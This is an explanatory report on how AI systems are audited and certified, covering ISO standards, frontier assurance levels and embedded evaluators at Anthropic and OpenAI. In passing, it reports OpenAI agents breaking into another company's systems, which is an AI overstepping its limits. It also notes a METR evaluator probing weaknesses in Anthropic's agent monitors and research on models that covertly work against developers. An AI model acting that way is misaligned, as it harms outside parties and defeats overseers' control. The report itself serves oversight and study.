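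The fairness results depended even more on the researchers' own judgement. The software was right about nearly 70% of white people and 62% of African Americans, a gap the researchers considered acceptable without giving a numerical limit. It was right about only 45.6% of people aged 70 and over, far below the minimum for the software as a whole, but it still passed. The researchers said they couldn't find more photographs of elderly people and that this group wasn't the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the software was put to other uses.

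That may be reasonable for an art installation. But a company selling the software for another purpose could write a similar explanation, and a customer who saw only the word "passed" wouldn't know about the problem. Outsiders can disagree with this verdict because the researchers published their figures. The AI Act doesn't require companies that assess themselves to publish comparable results.

The assessment covered only reliability and fairness, two of the questionnaire's six subjects. The researchers left out others with a similar level of risk because they didn't have time. They also acknowledged that passing doesn't amount to compliance with the AI Act, which puts emotion recognition in the same high-risk area as the stadium's face recognition software. This is one study of a small research system, by people who wanted to learn about certification and had nothing to sell. A company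 preparing to launch a product would have more reason to assess itself leniently.

### Do ISO/IEC 42001 certificates predict better systems?

No published study appears to have tested whether companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate produce more accurate, safer or fairer AI than companies without one. The standard dates only from December 2023, so researchers have had little time to study this.

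A certificate covers a company's management and not its individual systems, but good management could still lead to better products. For example, a company that has to name somebody responsible for complaints may notice sooner that its hiring tool is rejecting suitable people.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could be misleading. Careful companies may be more likely to apply for a certificate, in which case their products would have been better anyway. Or companies with a poor reputation may want one most. A better study would test products before and after their makers were certified, and compare the change with that in products from similar companies that hadn't applied. The testers shouldn't know which companies had certificates.

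A study comparing certified and uncertified companies would also have to be fairly large. If the true failure rates on an independent test were 30% for uncertified companies' products and 20% for certified companies' products, a simple comparison with one product per company would need about 290 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Researchers would also need an agreed test and a pass mark, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't supply.

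## Should standards bodies set rules for auditors instead?

A standards body could let auditors judge AI systems and write rules only for the auditors, covering their qualifications, their access to information, who pays them and what they publish. Such rules could fix some of the problems in New York, where employers commissioned bias audits and then did not publish the results. But they would not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Most new schemes for auditing AI also focus on catastrophic risks and do little to address discrimination.

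### ISO/IEC 42006 and accreditation

ISO and IEC already set rules for auditors in ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements specific to AI, such as what an audit team must know about the technology, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

Under the general standard, a certifier would audit the maker of the hiring tool in two stages. Its auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then examine how it works in practice. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certifier returns every year and does a fuller audit every third year. Anyone who has advised the company on its management system must wait two years before auditing it.

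An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that the certifier follows these rules. Its assessors read the certifier's files and watch some of its audits. The body can suspend or withdraw the certifier's accreditation.

This system is better at catching unqualified auditors than lenient ones, because the assessors see only a sample of audits and don't test the client's software themselves. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors falsified pollution readings.

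### Audit standards boards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent body that would keep revising the rules for AI audits. They distinguish AI standards, which define what a system or its maker must do, from audit standards, which define how an auditor should work. They give four main reasons why a fixed standard would fail:

- Committees often write a standard before developers have built the systems it will apply to. ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year.
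- Larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted, so the old tests don't cover them.
- People find new ways to use or misuse a model after its release.
- Other technology changes around the model. In early 2023 a program called AutoGPT let models that could only produce text carry out plans with several steps, a use that earlier audits had not tested.

The board would therefore have auditors examine both the finished product and how a company collects data, trains its models and handles safety concerns. It would give auditors the authority to investigate rather than give them a standard procedure to follow.

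Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors, regulators and the public to have a continuing say in the rules. That leaves open how many seats each group should have. One precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants. An AI board could limit the seats for AI companies and audit firms in the same way.

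The case against fixed standards is strongest for general-purpose models. But a hiring tool does much the same job every year, so a rule requiring auditors to report its miss rate for each group would still make sense after an update. Giving auditors more freedom could also make their results harder to compare. New York's auditors made inconsistent calculations even though the law gave them a formula.

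### Frontier audits and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing advanced AI. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both. The plan covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

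Audits can differ greatly in thoroughness, so the plan sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
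| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

With these labels, a reader could tell how much weight to give a clean report. At AAL-1, an auditor who found nothing wrong might not have seen the relevant evidence.

Depending on the level, auditors would interview staff and examine the model's internals, the training process, the company's use of computing power and records of its decisions. A few members of the audit team could review the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Findings would lapse once their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major update.

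Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics, disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A body like the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards.

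Several contributors work for organisations that assess or test technology, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. They know how audits work, but their employers could gain from a law that required more audits.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further on independence by not letting companies choose their auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, use the money to fund audits and assign an auditor to each one. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise, so it proposes that the government oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing itself.

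According to the memo, AI safety claims rely "entirely" on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That fairly describes most assessments that involve confidential information, but not CAISI's tests of Chinese models.

The Gujarat experiment provides some evidence for assigning auditors and paying them centrally, though it combined these changes with repeat measurements and rewards for accuracy.

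The opt-in fee has the same weakness as NIST's voluntary face recognition tests, because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in public procurement, which could give companies a reason to join.

### METR at Anthropic

While these plans remain proposals, some AI companies have started to let evaluators work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic. The evaluator tried to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

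In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can redact narrow categories of information agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

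Two METR publications in November show how much redactions can matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review. That right was much broader than the redaction categories it announced in October.

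The other publication estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted in the letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

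Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR disclosed those ties itself, and says it wasn't paid for its work on the speed of Anthropic's progress, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

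### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that OpenAI chose for a pilot:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
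- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's access falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models.

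OpenAI may also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can publicly state whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board can act on findings the public can't see. Transluce isn't taking payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

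Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep rumours out of the report, but it could also keep out a true warning from an employee. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

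Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, a possible conflict of interest for an independent assessor.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a narrow right to redact. They also recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the board fails to act. Transluce's pilot is only six weeks long, and its published dispute procedure ends with the board committee.

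### Independence, access, competence and fairness

| Model | Who picks the auditor | Access | Check on competence | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The company | Management records and staff | Accreditation | Only as part of how the company manages AI |
| Audit standards board | Would depend on the board's rules | The development process as well as the product | The board's rules | Included |
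| Frontier auditing plan | The company, with limits on shopping around | Deep, and greater at higher levels | Accreditation and an overseer | Not one of the four main risk categories |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Would depend on its standards | Accreditation | Would depend on its standards |
| METR at Anthropic | The company | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | The company's judgement | Not a stated focus |
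| OpenAI's assessors | The company | Selected models, data and documents | The company's judgement | Not a stated focus |

The four risk categories in the frontier auditing plan are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor could treat discrimination as unintended behaviour, but the list doesn't prioritise it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers only the risk of losing control of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

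Embedded evaluators would be well placed to test for discrimination. Companies can build hiring tools on general-purpose models, so an evaluator could give a model identical job applications under men's and women's names and compare the scores. If the scores differed, an evaluator with access to the training data might also find out why.

For the hiring tool, audit rules could require the auditor to use the employer's own applicants, obtain the raw counts and publish the results whatever they showed. A clearinghouse could assign the auditor. But two honest auditors could follow these rules and still reach opposite verdicts. If both found that the tool selects group B at 0.4 times the rate of group A, one might pass it because its precision is equal for both groups, while the other might fail it because of the gap in selection rates. Leaving the verdict to auditors therefore lets private firms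 decide what counts as fair, and they have no better claim to decide that than a standards committee.

Auditors of advanced models face a similar problem with safety. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks the evidence should be public, since nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they can't inspect. Redactions like those in METR's report make such judgements harder to inspect.

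### Are there enough auditors?

The teams are small for the work they do. METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

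Funding for AI evaluation is growing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. If AI companies pay for most of the growth, the new auditors may depend on the companies they assess.

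The shortage is a weaker objection to auditing ordinary products for fairness. Comparing a hiring tool's error rates takes statistical skill and good data, but not the rare expertise needed to detect deception in an advanced model. If 5,000 such products each needed 20 days of an auditor's time a year, 500 auditors working 200 days each could do the work. Britain's existing assurance firms could supply some of them. Accreditation could help customers find good auditors if it tested the accuracy of their results as well as their procedures.

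### Who writes the rules for auditors?

Rules for auditors can also favour the companies being audited or the auditors. BSI votes on ISO standards as Britain's national body, and it also sells the certificates that ISO/IEC 42006 applies to. In September 2026, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including giving a company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

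Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also provides for warning developers about such flaws in advance, but it puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. If an auditor finds that a hiring tool rejects too many suitable women, publishing the result doesn't help an attacker, and a delay exposes more applicants to the fault.

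Evaluators have begun writing rules too. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which independent evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it works under at OpenAI. Such a standard could help evaluators resist a company's terms, but the evaluators are still setting rules for themselves.

A public body such as the PCAOB would reduce both problems but not remove them. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and reworked some of those audits to improve its inspection results. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct. Waiting periods like those Brundage and colleagues propose might have made the leak less likely, but they wouldn't protect a board from political pressure. A government that approves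 the rules for auditors could remove fairness from them, much as the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance.
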